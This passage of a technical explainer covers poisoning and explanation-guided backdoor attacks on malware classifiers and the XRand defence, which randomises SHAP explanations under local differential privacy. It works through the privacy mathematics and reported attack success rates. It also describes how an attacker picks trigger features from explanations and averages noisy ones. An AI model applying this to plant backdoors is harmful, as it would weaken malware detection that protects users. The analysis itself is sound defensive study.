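They then simulated the effect on classifiers to avoid contaminating real data. With 1% of the harmless training apps mislabelled, a neural network set to flag 0.1% of harmless apps caught 43.3% of malware, down from 54.9%. The detection rate of gradient-boosted trees fell only from 85.2% to 83.9%. In a targeted attack, five mislabelled variants of TikTok, about 0.015% of the training set, made several classifiers flag the real app at a 1% false-alarm rate.

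Lan and colleagues made harmless apps look malicious, which weakens the assumption that attackers cannot influence labels. They did not make malware look harmless. Whether such files enter the training data also depends on a company's labelling rules. Under the rule used for EMBER, a file flagged by 13 engines counts as neither benign nor malicious, so it would not enter the labelled data. The experiment needed no model explanations, and it did not show that any company trained on the uploaded apps.

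At least one real case of feed poisoning is on record. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes how McAfee researchers found many variants of one ransomware program on VirusTotal. Someone had made them by rewriting the original file with a tool called metame. According to the original write-up, *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors began to classify the variants as the same ransomware even though most of them would not run, and the files poisoned the data that machine-learning models used to identify the ransomware. Neither account mentions a backdoor trigger or the use of explanations.

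The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that attackers are not currently using hidden triggers in the wild, but warns that this does not guarantee safety. The programme ran its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. A security company's private malware classifier would not normally be in such a repository, so a backdoor in one could have gone unnoticed.

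## Local differential privacy applied to an explanation

A company that wants to keep offering explanations can randomise them so attackers cannot be sure which features its model relies on. Local differential privacy (LDP) measures how much this randomness hides. LDP grew out of a method for asking embarrassing questions in surveys.

### Randomised response

People often refuse to answer sensitive survey questions, or lie. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way for them to answer while keeping the truth private. In one version, each person spins a spinner that the interviewer cannot see. The person says truthfully whether they belong to some group if it lands on "true", which happens with probability $p$, and says the opposite if it lands on "false". The interviewer cannot tell whether a statement is true, so anyone who says they belong to the group can plausibly deny that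 they do.

The interviewer can still estimate the share $\pi$ of people who belong to the group. If $\lambda$ is the expected share of "yes" answers, then

$$\lambda=p\,\pi+(1-p)(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{\lambda-(1-p)}{2p-1}.$$

For example, if $p$ is 0.75 and 40% of people say "yes", about 30% belong to the group. If $p$ is 0.5, the answers carry no information.

The noise makes the estimate less precise. Warner calculated that when half the population belongs to the group, a randomised survey with $p=0.75$ needs about 400 people to get a standard error of 5 percentage points. A direct survey needs about 100 if everyone tells the truth. In another of his examples, 40% of people belong to a minority and one in ten of them conceals it. With 1,000 respondents and $p=0.8$, the randomised survey's mean squared error is 37% of the direct survey's, provided that everyone follows the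 rules when using the spinner.

### The definition

A randomised procedure $\mathcal{A}$ satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two private inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every possible output $o$,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(x)=o]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(x')=o].$$

The number ε is the privacy budget. At ε = 0 the output must be independent of the private input, and with an infinite budget it can equal the input (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2014, *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy*).

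Warner's method satisfies the definition if people tell the truth with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Someone whose true answer is "yes" then says "yes" with that probability, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$. Dividing the first probability by the second gives $e^{\varepsilon}$, and the same holds for "no". If ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, people tell the truth 75% of the time.

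By Bayes' rule, the definition also means that one answer can multiply or divide an observer's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Suppose an interviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that someone belongs to the group, or odds of 1 to 9. If that person says "yes" and ε is ln 3, the odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. The limit holds whatever the interviewer already knows and however much computing power they have.

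### More than two answers

The method extends to questions with $m$ possible answers. The respondent gives the true answer with probability

$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+m-1}$$

and each of the others with probability $1/(e^{\varepsilon}+m-1)$. The ratio between the two is again $e^{\varepsilon}$.

Suppose a service has to name the feature that pushes its malware classifier most strongly towards "benign", and can name either the true feature or any of 50 others. With $m=51$ and ε = 1, it names the true feature with probability 2.718/52.718, or about 5.2%, and each of the others with probability 1.9%. The table shows the probability of naming the true feature at other values of ε.

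| ε | Truth kept, 2 answers | Truth kept, 51 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 5.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.8% |

Comparing two mechanisms by ε alone can mislead, because the effect of ε depends on the number of possible answers. With ε = 5, the service almost always gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question, but it gives a false answer about a quarter of the time when there are 51 possible answers.

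*Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* (2016) proves that Warner's method gives the best possible estimate of a population's answers to a yes-or-no question at every ε. When a question has more than two possible answers, no single method is always best. Kairouz and colleagues studied how well an analyst can tell two populations apart from randomised answers, and found that the $m$-answer method is optimal for this task when ε is large enough. When ε is small, it is better to send one noisy bit showing which population the true answer fits better. In their tests with six possible answers and a small ε, the $m$-answer method sometimes preserved only 10% as much information as the best mechanism.

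### Adding up budgets

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) treats composition and post-processing as core properties of differential privacy. Composition means that privacy budgets add up. If someone answers two questions with independent noise, the probability of a particular pair of answers is the product of the two answers' probabilities. The ratios bounded by the definition multiply too, so the pair satisfies the definition with a budget of $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$.

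A company with a fixed total budget therefore has to divide it. *Causal Discovery Under Local Privacy* (2023) describes the simplest way, randomising each attribute of a record separately with budgets that sum to ε. Suppose the company does this for its ten most important features, each with 51 possible answers. If the total budget is 1, each feature gets 0.1 and the company reports its true answer 2.2% of the time, hardly more than the 2.0% expected by chance. To report each true answer 5.2% of the time, the company needs a total budget of 10.

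The actual loss of privacy can be smaller than the sum of the budgets. Warner suggested measuring incomes in five classes by asking each person five randomised yes-or-no questions, one per class. With a budget of ln 3 for each question, the sum is about 5.5. But two people in different classes have different true answers to only two of the five questions. Their probabilities of giving any particular set of answers therefore differ by a factor of at most 3 × 3 = 9, which corresponds to a budget of about 2.2.

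The post-processing property means that later computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee. If an analyst applies a function $g$ to the output, each result $t$ comes from the set of original outputs that $g$ maps to $t$. The definition limits the probability ratio for every output in that set, so it limits the ratio for the whole set. An attacker who sorts, sums or trains a model on a noisy answer learns no more about the private input than the answer already disclosed. This protection ends if the later computation uses the private input again. A service that randomises its feature ranking and then consults the true ranking to write each explanation has to account for the second use separately.

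### Storing the noise

If the respondent draws fresh noise for each answer, an attacker can repeat the question and average the answers. In the example with 51 features and ε = 1, 1,000 independent answers would include the true feature about 52 times and each of the others about 19 times, so the true one would stand out.

Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, give a starker example. Suppose a person tells the truth 75% of the time and says "yes" in 75 of 100 answers. If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at first, the chance that the true answer is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. RAPPOR is a system for collecting statistics from users' software, and Google used it in the Chrome browser to study, among other things, malicious changes to people's settings. It prevents averaging in two steps:

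1. The user's software randomises the true value once, stores the result and uses it in place of the truth from then on.
2. For each report, the software adds fresh noise to the stored value, so that the value cannot serve as a fingerprint for tracking the user.

An attacker who collects enough reports can eventually work out the stored value. But that value is itself a randomised response, and the reports are post-processing of it, so its privacy budget covers any number of reports. Nguyen and colleagues also perturb XRand's aggregated explanation only once and keep the result.

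Storing the noise works less well if the true value changes over time. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the guarantee weakens when successive values are related. In their extreme example, users report their age in days every day, and an attacker can eventually combine the reports to find the true age. A malware classifier's successive feature rankings are probably related too, since a company that retrains on mostly the same data will get a similar ranking. If the company draws new noise with ε = 1 after each monthly retraining, a year's rankings have a combined budget of 12. If it keeps the old noisy ranking instead, its explanations gradually become out of date.

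### Local and central privacy

In *What Can We Learn Privately?*, Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008) distinguish the central model of privacy from the local model. In the central model, people give their true data to a trusted agency, which adds noise to the statistics it publishes. In the local model, each person keeps their true data and shares only a randomised version. Central differential privacy compares databases that differ in one person's record. Local differential privacy compares any two values that one person's data could have, so it is equivalent to central differential privacy applied to a database with one record.

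Local privacy removes the need to trust an agency, but it makes the results less accurate. If 10,000 people answer a yes-or-no question with ε = ln 3, a trusted agency can publish the number of "yes" answers with noise that has a standard deviation of about 1.3 people. If each person randomises their own answer instead, the noise in the estimated count has a standard deviation of about 87 people. Kairouz and colleagues found that, for small ε, local privacy reduces the effective sample size in hypothesis tests from $n$ to about $\varepsilon^2 n$. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that local methods need exponentially more data than central ones for some learning tasks.

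Local differential privacy is usually applied to settings such as surveys, where many people hide their own data from one collector. In an explanation service, one company instead hides a property of its own model from many users. The local definition can still apply because the secret is a single item, the feature ranking, even though one organisation answering outsiders' questions resembles the central model of differential privacy.

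In a survey, local differential privacy adds noise that protects each person's answer but averages out in the total, which is what the researcher wants. An explanation service has to protect the total, because the attacker uses it, while each customer wants an accurate explanation of one prediction. Fresh noise in each explanation therefore harms the customer more than the attacker, who can average it out over many explanations.

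In the earlier example, an attacker needed about 800 files to tell two similar features apart. If the service adds independent noise to every attribution, with a standard deviation of 5 (ten times that of the attributions themselves), individual explanations become almost useless. But the attacker can still tell the features apart with about 80,800 files, roughly a hundred times as many. Oksuz and colleagues also warn that attackers can aggregate repeated noisy explanations. To hide the total permanently, a service has to draw noise once, store it, and use it to shift many explanations in the same direction.

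### Choosing what to protect

A guarantee of differential privacy is incomplete until someone says what the private input is. Oksuz and colleagues write an explanation as

$$e(x)=\phi(f_D,x;R),$$

where $f_D$ is a model trained on the dataset $D$, $x$ is the user's query and $R$ is anything else the explainer uses, such as SHAP's background samples. Each of these could be the secret, and so could the feature ranking, which is a property of $f_D$.

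| Private input | Inputs that must look alike | What an attacker might otherwise learn |
|---|---|---|
| A training record | Training sets that differ in one record | Whether someone's record was used for training |
| The user's query | Any two queries | Details of the person or file explained |
| The explainer's reference data | Reference sets that differ in one record | Details of the records in the reference set |
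| The model's feature ranking | Any two rankings in a stated set | Which features to use in a trigger |

A company can protect training records by training the model under differential privacy. Post-processing extends the guarantee to explanations computed from that model, provided they use no other private data. But removing one record from a large training set barely changes the model's feature ranking, so the company could publish the entire ranking without breaking the guarantee, and an attacker could still use it to build a backdoor.

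Protecting the query matters when outsiders obtain someone else's explanation. If the model is linear and its features are independent, anyone who knows the weights and the features' averages can calculate the query's exact feature values from the SHAP values, except where a weight is zero. Oksuz and colleagues point out that private training does not prevent this, because the query need not be in the training data. Applying LDP to the query would make the service return almost the same distribution of explanations for any file, so the explanations would be of little use. It also would not stop a backdoor attacker, who already knows the contents of the files they submit.

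Some mechanisms protect the explainer's reference data, but the explanation can still reveal which features the model relies on. To interfere with an attacker's choice of trigger, a mechanism has to treat the feature ranking as private, as XRand does.

### Which rankings must look alike

The definition compares pairs of inputs, so its strength depends on which pairs it covers. Customers can easily overlook this. The 2025 guidelines for evaluating differential-privacy claims from NIST, the US standards agency, give the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify the people in a database. For a feature ranking, a company could define which inputs are comparable in at least three ways.

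The broadest set contains every possible ranking of EMBER's 2,351 features. With ε = 1, any explanation the service returns would have to be at least 37% as likely if the model ranked its features in the reverse order. This would hinder an attacker, but it would also prevent honest users from learning much about the model.

A much narrower choice is to compare only rankings that differ by a swap of two neighbouring features. This allows accurate explanations but gives little protection against large changes in a feature's rank. Moving a feature from 1st place to 51st takes 50 swaps, and each one multiplies the allowed probability ratio by $e^{ε}$. Even with ε = 0.1 per swap, the service could be $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely to return a given explanation under one ranking as under the other. Exact positions also matter little to the attacker, since a trigger with ten features can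 use the top ten in any order.

A company could instead protect membership of the top $k$. Suppose it publishes a list of 60 candidate features and treats any ten of them as a possible top ten. Two sets are neighbours if they differ in one member, so each set has 10 × 50 = 500 neighbours. If the privacy budget between neighbours is ε, the budget between sets with no members in common is at most 10ε. Protecting membership matches the attacker's goal more closely, and features outside the list need no noise.

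The list of candidates has to be the same for every model the guarantee covers. Suppose the company takes the list from its own model's ranking, and the file's timestamp is on the list for one possible model but not for another. If the service names the timestamp, an attacker can rule out the second model. The probability of that output is positive for one model and zero for the other, so no finite ε satisfies the definition. The company can avoid this by choosing the list without looking at the model, or by guaranteeing only that models with the same list are hard to tell apart. The weaker guarantee lets an attacker narrow the search from 2,351 features to 60.

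Even a well-chosen set leaves the attacker with what they already knew. Suppose an attacker uses a surrogate model to estimate a 90% chance that a certain feature is in the top ten. A randomised explanation with a privacy budget of 1 for that question can divide those 9-to-1 odds by at most 2.7, so the attacker will still be at least 77% sure.

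## How XRand randomises explanations

XRand hides the top of a classifier's feature ranking by swapping some of the highest-ranked features with lower-ranked ones. The service chooses the swaps at random, then adjusts every explanation it returns so that an attacker who adds up explanations gets the altered ranking. Oksuz and colleagues call XRand a useful "local-DP-style" precedent and note that its evaluation covers only backdoor attacks.

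Step 1 of the algorithm chooses the exchanges using the aggregated explanation, and Step 2 alters the explanation of each file a user submits. Nguyen and colleagues present both steps as one procedure that takes the user's file as input. But the exchanges must stay the same for every query, so a service must run Step 1 in advance and store the result.

### Step 1: measuring what each exchange costs

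The service explains every file in its own training data, adds up the explanations and sorts the features by their totals. XRand tries to hide the top $k$ features, and the next $\tau$ features form the swap window. Each top-$k$ feature either keeps its place or swaps places with one feature from the window. Nguyen and colleagues set $k$ to the number of features in the attacker's trigger and $\tau$ to 50 in their experiments. A real service would have to guess how large a trigger to expect.

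The printed algorithm sorts the totals in descending order. When a model outputs the probability of malware, as the paper's model does, the features that point most strongly to goodware have the most negative totals and end up last. To protect them, the service has to reverse the signs before sorting. The examples below use reversed signs, so a higher score means a stronger push towards "benign".

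Exchanging two features makes explanations less faithful, and XRand measures by how much. Let $\mathcal{L}(x)$ be the explanation loss defined earlier, the weighted squared error between the model's outputs near file $x$ and the linear function built from the explanation. Let $\mathcal{L}_{ij}(x)$ be the loss after features $i$ and $j$ trade attributions. The average change over the $N$ training files is

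$$\Delta(i,j)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl|\mathcal{L}(x_n)-\mathcal{L}_{ij}(x_n)\bigr|.$$

In the earlier two-feature example, swapping the attributions raised the loss from about 1.1 to about 19. If every file were like that one, $\Delta$ would be about 18.

Some algebra that Nguyen and colleagues leave out shows which exchanges are cheap. If features $i$ and $j$ have attributions $w_i$ and $w_j$, trading them changes the linear function's output at a neighbouring input $z$ by

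$$(w_j-w_i)(z_i-z_j).$$

An exchange therefore does little harm to the explanation if the two features usually have similar attributions or usually take the same value in the neighbouring inputs.

Because of the absolute value, $\Delta$ measures change in either direction. SHAP does not minimise this loss, so an exchange can occasionally make an explanation more faithful by this measure. XRand treats such an improvement the same as an equally large drop in faithfulness.

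### Step 1: drawing the exchanges

XRand turns the costs into shares. For a top feature $i$, the share of window feature $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{e^{-\Delta(i,j)}}{\sum_{t=k+1}^{k+\tau}e^{-\Delta(i,t)}}.$$

The shares add up to 1, and cheaper partners get larger ones. XRand then keeps feature $i$ in place with probability

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+\tau-1}$$

and exchanges it with feature $j$ with probability

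$$q_{ij}=\frac{\tau-1}{e^{\beta}+\tau-1}\,s_{ij}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ controls how often features remain in place. The service makes one draw for each of the $k$ top features and stores the resulting exchanges in a list, $S$.

Suppose $k$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 3, so the features ranked 1st and 2nd can swap places with those ranked 3rd to 5th. If the first draw leaves feature 1 in place and the second swaps feature 2 with feature 4, then $S$ contains only the pair (2, 4), and the new order is 1, 4, 3, 2, 5.

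### The limit on β

A larger $\beta$ preserves more of the true ranking, so the privacy budget has to limit it. Theorem 1 in the paper states that XRand satisfies $\varepsilon_i$-LDP when it randomises top feature $i$, provided that

$$\beta\;\le\;\varepsilon_i+\ln(\tau-1)+\ln\Bigl(\min_j s_{ij}\Bigr).$$

The proof takes keeping a feature as the most likely outcome and divides its probability by that of the least likely exchange. The condition on $\beta$ makes this ratio at most $e^{\varepsilon_i}$.

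Nguyen and colleagues add up the budgets of the separate features because XRand randomises each one independently. The total budget is

$$\varepsilon=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\varepsilon_i.$$

Interpreting the total budget requires knowing $k$. If a total of 10 is split equally, each feature gets a budget of 2 when $k$ is 5, but only about 0.16 when $k$ is 64.

The smallest share usually differs between top features, and so does the limit on $\beta$. The paper writes $\beta$ without an index. A service can either give each feature its own $\beta$ or use one value low enough for all. The single value would keep most features in place less often than the theorem allows.

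### A simpler form of the probabilities

The paper stops at this bound, which makes it hard to see how much of the ranking XRand preserves. Putting the largest allowed $\beta$ back into the probabilities gives a clearer answer. Write $m$ for the smallest share, $\min_j s_{ij}$. At the limit, $e^{\beta}=e^{\varepsilon_i}(\tau-1)\,m$. The factor $\tau-1$ then cancels, leaving

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_i}m}{1+e^{\varepsilon_i}m},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{1+e^{\varepsilon_i}m}.$$

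If every exchange costs the same, each share is $1/\tau$, and the probability of keeping the feature is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_i}}{e^{\varepsilon_i}+\tau}.$$

This is ordinary randomised response with $\tau+1$ possible answers, namely the true feature and its $\tau$ possible replacements. The original expression for $p_i$ looks like randomised response with only $\tau$ answers, but the limit on $\beta$ corrects for the difference. With 50 equally likely replacements, the largest allowed $\beta$ is $\varepsilon_i-0.02$.

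The table applies the simpler form to $k=10$ and $\tau=50$, with equal costs and the total budget split equally. These figures follow from the formulas and do not appear in the paper.

| Total budget ε | Budget per feature | Chance of keeping each top feature | Average number of the ten kept | Chance of keeping none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.2% | 0.2 | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 5.2% | 0.5 | 59% |
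| 20 | 2 | 12.9% | 1.3 | 25% |
| 50 | 5 | 74.8% | 7.5 | about 0.0001% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.8% | 10.0 | almost 0% |

At a total budget of 10, XRand still moves more than nine of the ten top features on average, but at a budget of 100 it usually changes nothing.

The behaviour changes between total budgets of 20 and 50. Each feature has an even chance of staying when $\varepsilon_i$ equals $\ln\tau$, which is about 3.9 for a window of 50 and corresponds to a total budget of about 39. *Discrete Distribution Estimation under Local Privacy* describes telling the truth half the time as an intuitively reasonable notion of plausible deniability. By that standard, a total budget in the high thirties would be defensible, though it is far larger than the budgets of about 1 used in the survey examples.

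A wider window makes a top feature less likely to stay. With a budget of 1 per feature, doubling the window to 100 features lowers each top feature's chance of staying from 5.2% to 2.6%. Nguyen and colleagues note that a larger $\tau$ lets the top features move to more positions, but tends to move them further from the top, which damages the explanation more.

An equal split of the budget hides the most features when the total is small, though the paper does not require one. With a total of 10, an equal split keeps about 0.5 of a feature out of ten on average. Giving two features a budget of 5 each and the other eight nothing would keep about 1.7.

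### What unequal costs do

XRand is more likely to exchange a feature with a partner that does little damage. But when the damage varies between partners, the feature is also less likely to stay where it is.

Suppose the budget is 1 and a top feature has three possible partners, with costs of 0, 1 and 2. The second column below shows what would happen if all three costs were equal.

| Outcome | Equal costs | Costs of 0, 1 and 2 |
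|---|---|---|
| Feature stays | 47.5% | 19.7% |
| Exchange with the first partner | 17.5% | 53.4% |
| Exchange with the second partner | 17.5% | 19.7% |
| Exchange with the third partner | 17.5% | 7.2% |

When an exchange happens, it now usually involves the least damaging partner, but the feature stays less than half as often as before. Under Theorem 1, when the budget is 1, the chance of staying and the chance of the least likely exchange can differ by a factor of at most $e$. Making an exchange with the third partner less likely therefore also lowers the chance of staying.

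In this example, the feature is more likely to move to the first partner's place than to stay in its own. This happens whenever the gap between the highest and lowest costs exceeds $\varepsilon_i$. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that staying is the most likely outcome, so it does not cover such cases.

The smallest of $\tau$ shares cannot exceed $1/\tau$, so the percentages for equal costs are the highest that the theorem allows. A single partner with a higher cost can make them much lower, for example when 49 of the 50 window features have the same cost and the last has a cost that is 3 higher.

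| Total budget ε, ten features | Kept, all costs equal | Kept, one partner costs 3 more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| 20 | 12.9% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 74.8% | 13.1% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 95.7% |

XRand would almost never choose the high-loss partner, but including it in the window reduces the number of top features that survive at a total budget of 50 from seven or eight to about one. Removing it would restore the original figures almost exactly.

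These results depend on the scale of the changes in explanation loss, and XRand has no parameter to set it. The loss is a sum over neighbouring inputs, so an explainer that generates twice as many similar neighbours doubles every change. The partner that raises the loss most would then raise it by 6 more than the others, and the chance of keeping a feature at a total budget of 50 would fall from 13.1% to 0.7%. Measuring the model's output in logits instead of probabilities also affects the loss. Two services with the same $k$, $\tau$ and $\varepsilon$ could therefore return very different explanations.

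The earlier two-feature example used logits and gave a cost of 18. XRand would be about 66 million times less likely to choose a partner with that cost than one with a cost of zero. If the window contained both, XRand would hardly ever keep the top feature in place, even with a budget of 10 for that feature alone. Costs on the probability scale may well be much smaller, because outputs lie between 0 and 1 and most of the 2,351 attributions are probably tiny. In that case, the costs would have little effect and the exchanges would be close to uniform.

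### Step 2: altering each explanation

When a user submits a file, the service computes its ordinary SHAP explanation and then changes some attributions to match the stored exchanges. It first converts each exchange into inequalities. Write $w'_{(r)}$ for the new attribution of the feature that originally ranked $r$th in the aggregated explanation. For an exchange of ranks $i$ and $j$, Nguyen and colleagues require

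$$w'_{(i+1)}\le w'_{(j)}\le w'_{(i-1)},\qquad w'_{(j+1)}\le w'_{(i)}\le w'_{(j-1)}.$$

The first pair of inequalities puts feature $j$ between the old neighbours of feature $i$, and the second puts $i$ between the old neighbours of $j$. If $i$ is the top feature, nothing ranks above it, so the service can leave out the condition involving a higher-ranked neighbour.

XRand then looks for the change $\phi$ that obeys all these inequalities at the smallest cost in faithfulness:

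$$\min_{\phi}\;\sum_{z\in N(x)}\bigl(g_{\phi}(z)-f(z)\bigr)^2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-x\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)+\lambda\lVert\phi\rVert.$$

Here $g_{\phi}$ is the linear function built from the altered attributions $w_x+\phi$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for large changes. Features that appear in no inequality keep their original attributions. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global, and standard software can solve it reliably.

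XRand deals with an attacker who adds up explanations by applying the inequalities to each explanation separately. If feature C scores no higher than feature D in every explanation, C's total cannot exceed D's, no matter which files the attacker chose or how many.

Suppose a file has the following scores, and Step 1 has swapped B and D. The inequalities require the order A, D, C, B, E. For simplicity, suppose also that the loss is the sum of the squared changes.

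| Feature | Original score | Score if B and D trade places | Score that XRand chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| E | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum of squared changes | – | 0.32 | 0.08 |

XRand makes the scores of B and D equal rather than swapping them, because the inequalities allow ties and a tie adds only a quarter as much as a full swap to the objective being minimised. In general, if the best explanation without the inequalities would violate them, the best one that obeys them must satisfy at least one of them with equality. In a file where D already outscores B, the scores may remain further apart, so D can still have the higher total. But anyone who receives an explanation can see that several of its features have exactly the same score.

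Requiring the altered order in every file is also stricter than requiring it only in the totals. A feature that ranks first overall can have little effect in a particular file, or even the opposite effect. In the example, D must score at least as high as C and no higher than A in every file, including files where A's true score is the lowest of the five. XRand then has to change the explanation to remove an ordinary difference between that file and the average, in addition to any change needed to hide the ranking.

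Unlike SHAP values, the altered attributions may not sum to the model's output minus the baseline, because the changes in $\phi$ do not have to sum to zero. The loss discourages large discrepancies if the neighbouring inputs include the file itself or others very close to it. A service could also require the changes to sum to zero, and the problem would remain convex.

XRand leaves most of the explanation unchanged. According to Theorem 2 in the paper, all the squared error comes from the first $k+\tau$ features, which are 60 of EMBER's 2,351 when $k$ is 10 and $\tau$ is 50. As printed, however, the paper's inequalities also allow the 61st feature's attribution to change when XRand swaps a feature with the 60th, because that swap brings the 61st into an inequality.

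### When exchanges interfere with each other

The ten draws are independent, so two top features can draw the same partner. One feature cannot take two places at once, and Nguyen and colleagues do not say what XRand should do in that case. With $k=10$, $\tau=50$ and equal costs, the chance that at least two of the ten draw the same partner is as follows:

| Total budget ε | Chance of a shared partner |
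|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 50 | 5% |
| 100 | below 0.001% |

At the budgets that give strong protection, at least two top features are more likely than not to draw the same partner. Unequal swap penalties would probably raise that chance, since the same partner may carry a low penalty for several top features. A service could prevent this by removing each partner from the window once a feature has drawn it. However, the draws would then no longer be independent, and the paper uses their independence to justify adding up the budgets.

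Nguyen and colleagues require $\tau\ge k$, which at least makes it possible for every top feature to have a different partner. They appear to break this rule in one experiment, where they fix $\tau$ at 50 and set $k$ to the trigger size, which goes up to 64 for EmberNN.

Exchanges can also interfere when the partners are different. The printed inequalities compare each feature with the old neighbours of its new place, and those neighbours may have moved as well. Suppose XRand exchanges feature 1 with feature 14, and feature 2 with feature 30. Feature 30 should now rank second, just below feature 14. Yet the inequalities for the second exchange say that feature 30 cannot score higher than feature 1, and those for the first exchange say that feature 1 cannot score higher than feature 13. Together they require

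$$w'_{(3)}\le w'_{(30)}\le w'_{(1)}\le w'_{(13)}.$$

The intended ranking puts feature 30 above feature 3, and feature 3 above feature 13. It can satisfy these inequalities only if all four features tie. Otherwise, feature 13 ranks above the feature meant to be second.

This problem matters because exchanges are common. At a total budget of 10, XRand moves more than nine of the ten top features on average, so nearly every exchange has a neighbour that has also moved.

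The inequalities leave a smaller gap when the feature ranked $k$th draws the feature ranked just below it. Two of the four inequalities then compare a feature with itself, and the original order satisfies the other two, so XRand records the exchange but nothing forces the two features to change places.

The service could fix both problems simply by applying all the exchanges to the ranking first and then requiring each feature to score no higher than the one above it in the new ranking. With $k=10$ and $\tau=50$, this takes 59 inequalities, which are the same for every query. Nguyen and colleagues may have done something similar in their code, but the inequalities in the paper do not work this way.

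### How much computation XRand needs

Step 1 takes most of the computation. It recalculates the loss for each of the $N$ training files and each of the $k\tau$ possible exchanges, so the computation grows in proportion to $k$, $\tau$ and $N$. Since $\tau$ must be at least $k$, the computation grows at least as fast as $k^2$.

With $k=10$ and $\tau=50$, each explanation has 500 possible exchanges. For a dataset the size of EMBER's labelled training set, the service would have to explain 600,000 files and calculate 300 million losses, one for each possible exchange in each explanation. If each loss covers 1,000 neighbouring inputs, that means calculating 300 billion squared errors. The paper gives no running times.

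Two shortcuts would make this much cheaper, although the paper mentions neither:

- The model's outputs do not change when two attributions trade places, so the service can score the neighbours once and reuse the results. That takes 600 million model evaluations instead of 300 billion. The formula for the change in the linear function also lets the service update each error without adding up 2,351 terms again.
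- The cost $\Delta(i,j)$ is an average, so the service can estimate it from a random sample. Using 6,000 files would cut the work on exchanges by a factor of 100.

Even with these shortcuts, a vendor with 50 million training files would have to explain a large share of them to get the aggregated ranking, unless it used sampling for that too. The service also has to repeat Step 1 each time it retrains the model if its explanations are to match the new version.

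Step 2 adds a small optimisation problem to every query. Ten exchanges produce at most 40 inequalities involving at most 41 attributions. Nguyen and colleagues point to existing solvers such as CVXPY, a Python library for convex optimisation. The inequalities stay the same between queries, and only the file's SHAP values and the model's outputs on neighbouring inputs change. For a service that already runs KernelSHAP, which evaluates the model many times for each file, the optimisation would probably add little to the computation needed for an explanation. The added computation could matter more for a service that uses TreeSHAP, which needs no neighbouring inputs, because XRand would have to generate and score them for every query.

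## What XRand's experiments measured

Nguyen and colleagues built backdoor triggers from XRand's explanations to see how often the attack still worked, and erased the features XRand ranked highest to see whether its explanations were still faithful to the model. XRand did very well against the one attacker they tried, who relied entirely on the service's explanations. The evidence on faithfulness is weaker, because the erasure test removes hundreds of features from each file while XRand exchanges only about ten pairs.

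### Attack success with altered explanations

The attacker used the combined strategy of Severi and colleagues against the same two EMBER classifiers as in 2021, with triggers of 10 features for LightGBM and 16 for EmberNN. Nguyen and colleagues set $k$ to the trigger size and used a swap window of 50 features. The attacker could alter any feature, including the hashed ones, which made the test harder for XRand. In 2021, limiting the combined attack to 17 editable features had cut its success against LightGBM from about 76% to 17% at 1% poisoning.

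The table gives the success rates that Nguyen and colleagues report at 1% poisoning, including results for the PDF and Android classifiers from the 2021 work.

| Data | Model | Trigger features | Total budget ε | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | LightGBM | 10 | 1 | 10.2% |
| EMBER | EmberNN | 16 | 10 | 5.3% |
| Contagio (PDF files) | Random forest | 30 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Drebin (Android apps) | Linear support vector machine | 30 | 10 | 7% |

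For LightGBM, the result fell from 77.8% to 10.2%. The EMBER charts start at a budget of 100 and have no separate point for ordinary SHAP explanations, so 77.8% is probably the result at 100, where XRand rarely changes anything. It is close to the 76.3% that Severi and colleagues got with 8 features.

The paper's text doesn't give the attack's success rate without XRand for the other three models. Severi and colleagues' attack succeeded 88.9% of the time against EmberNN with the same trigger size and poisoning rate, so XRand's reduction on that model was probably very large. Their PDF attack succeeded 79% of the time at 1.5% poisoning and their Android attack 57% at 2%, both with limits on which features the attacker could alter. Those conditions differ too much from Nguyen and colleagues' to show exactly how much XRand reduced the attack's success on the PDF and Android datasets.

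Nguyen and colleagues say that XRand performs better with EmberNN, but the two EMBER results come from different privacy budgets. In both cases, the budget per feature is so small that XRand moves nearly all the top features. The attacker's trigger therefore consists mostly of features that really rank just below the top $k$, and the low success rates show that such a trigger works badly. Adding up the explanations again after discarding files does not help the attacker, because each explanation already follows the altered order.

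The success rate also counts malware that would have evaded a clean model. In Tian and colleagues' tests, a combined trigger of 16 features got about 81% of malware past a similar, unpoisoned network. Much of the fall in the success rate against EmberNN may therefore come from losing this evasion effect, because second-rank features make malware look less like goodware. Nguyen and colleagues also found that extra poison made less difference to EmberNN than to LightGBM, as one would expect if evasion accounted for much of the success rate. The company benefits either way, but running the same triggers against a clean model would have shown how much XRand weakens the backdoor itself.

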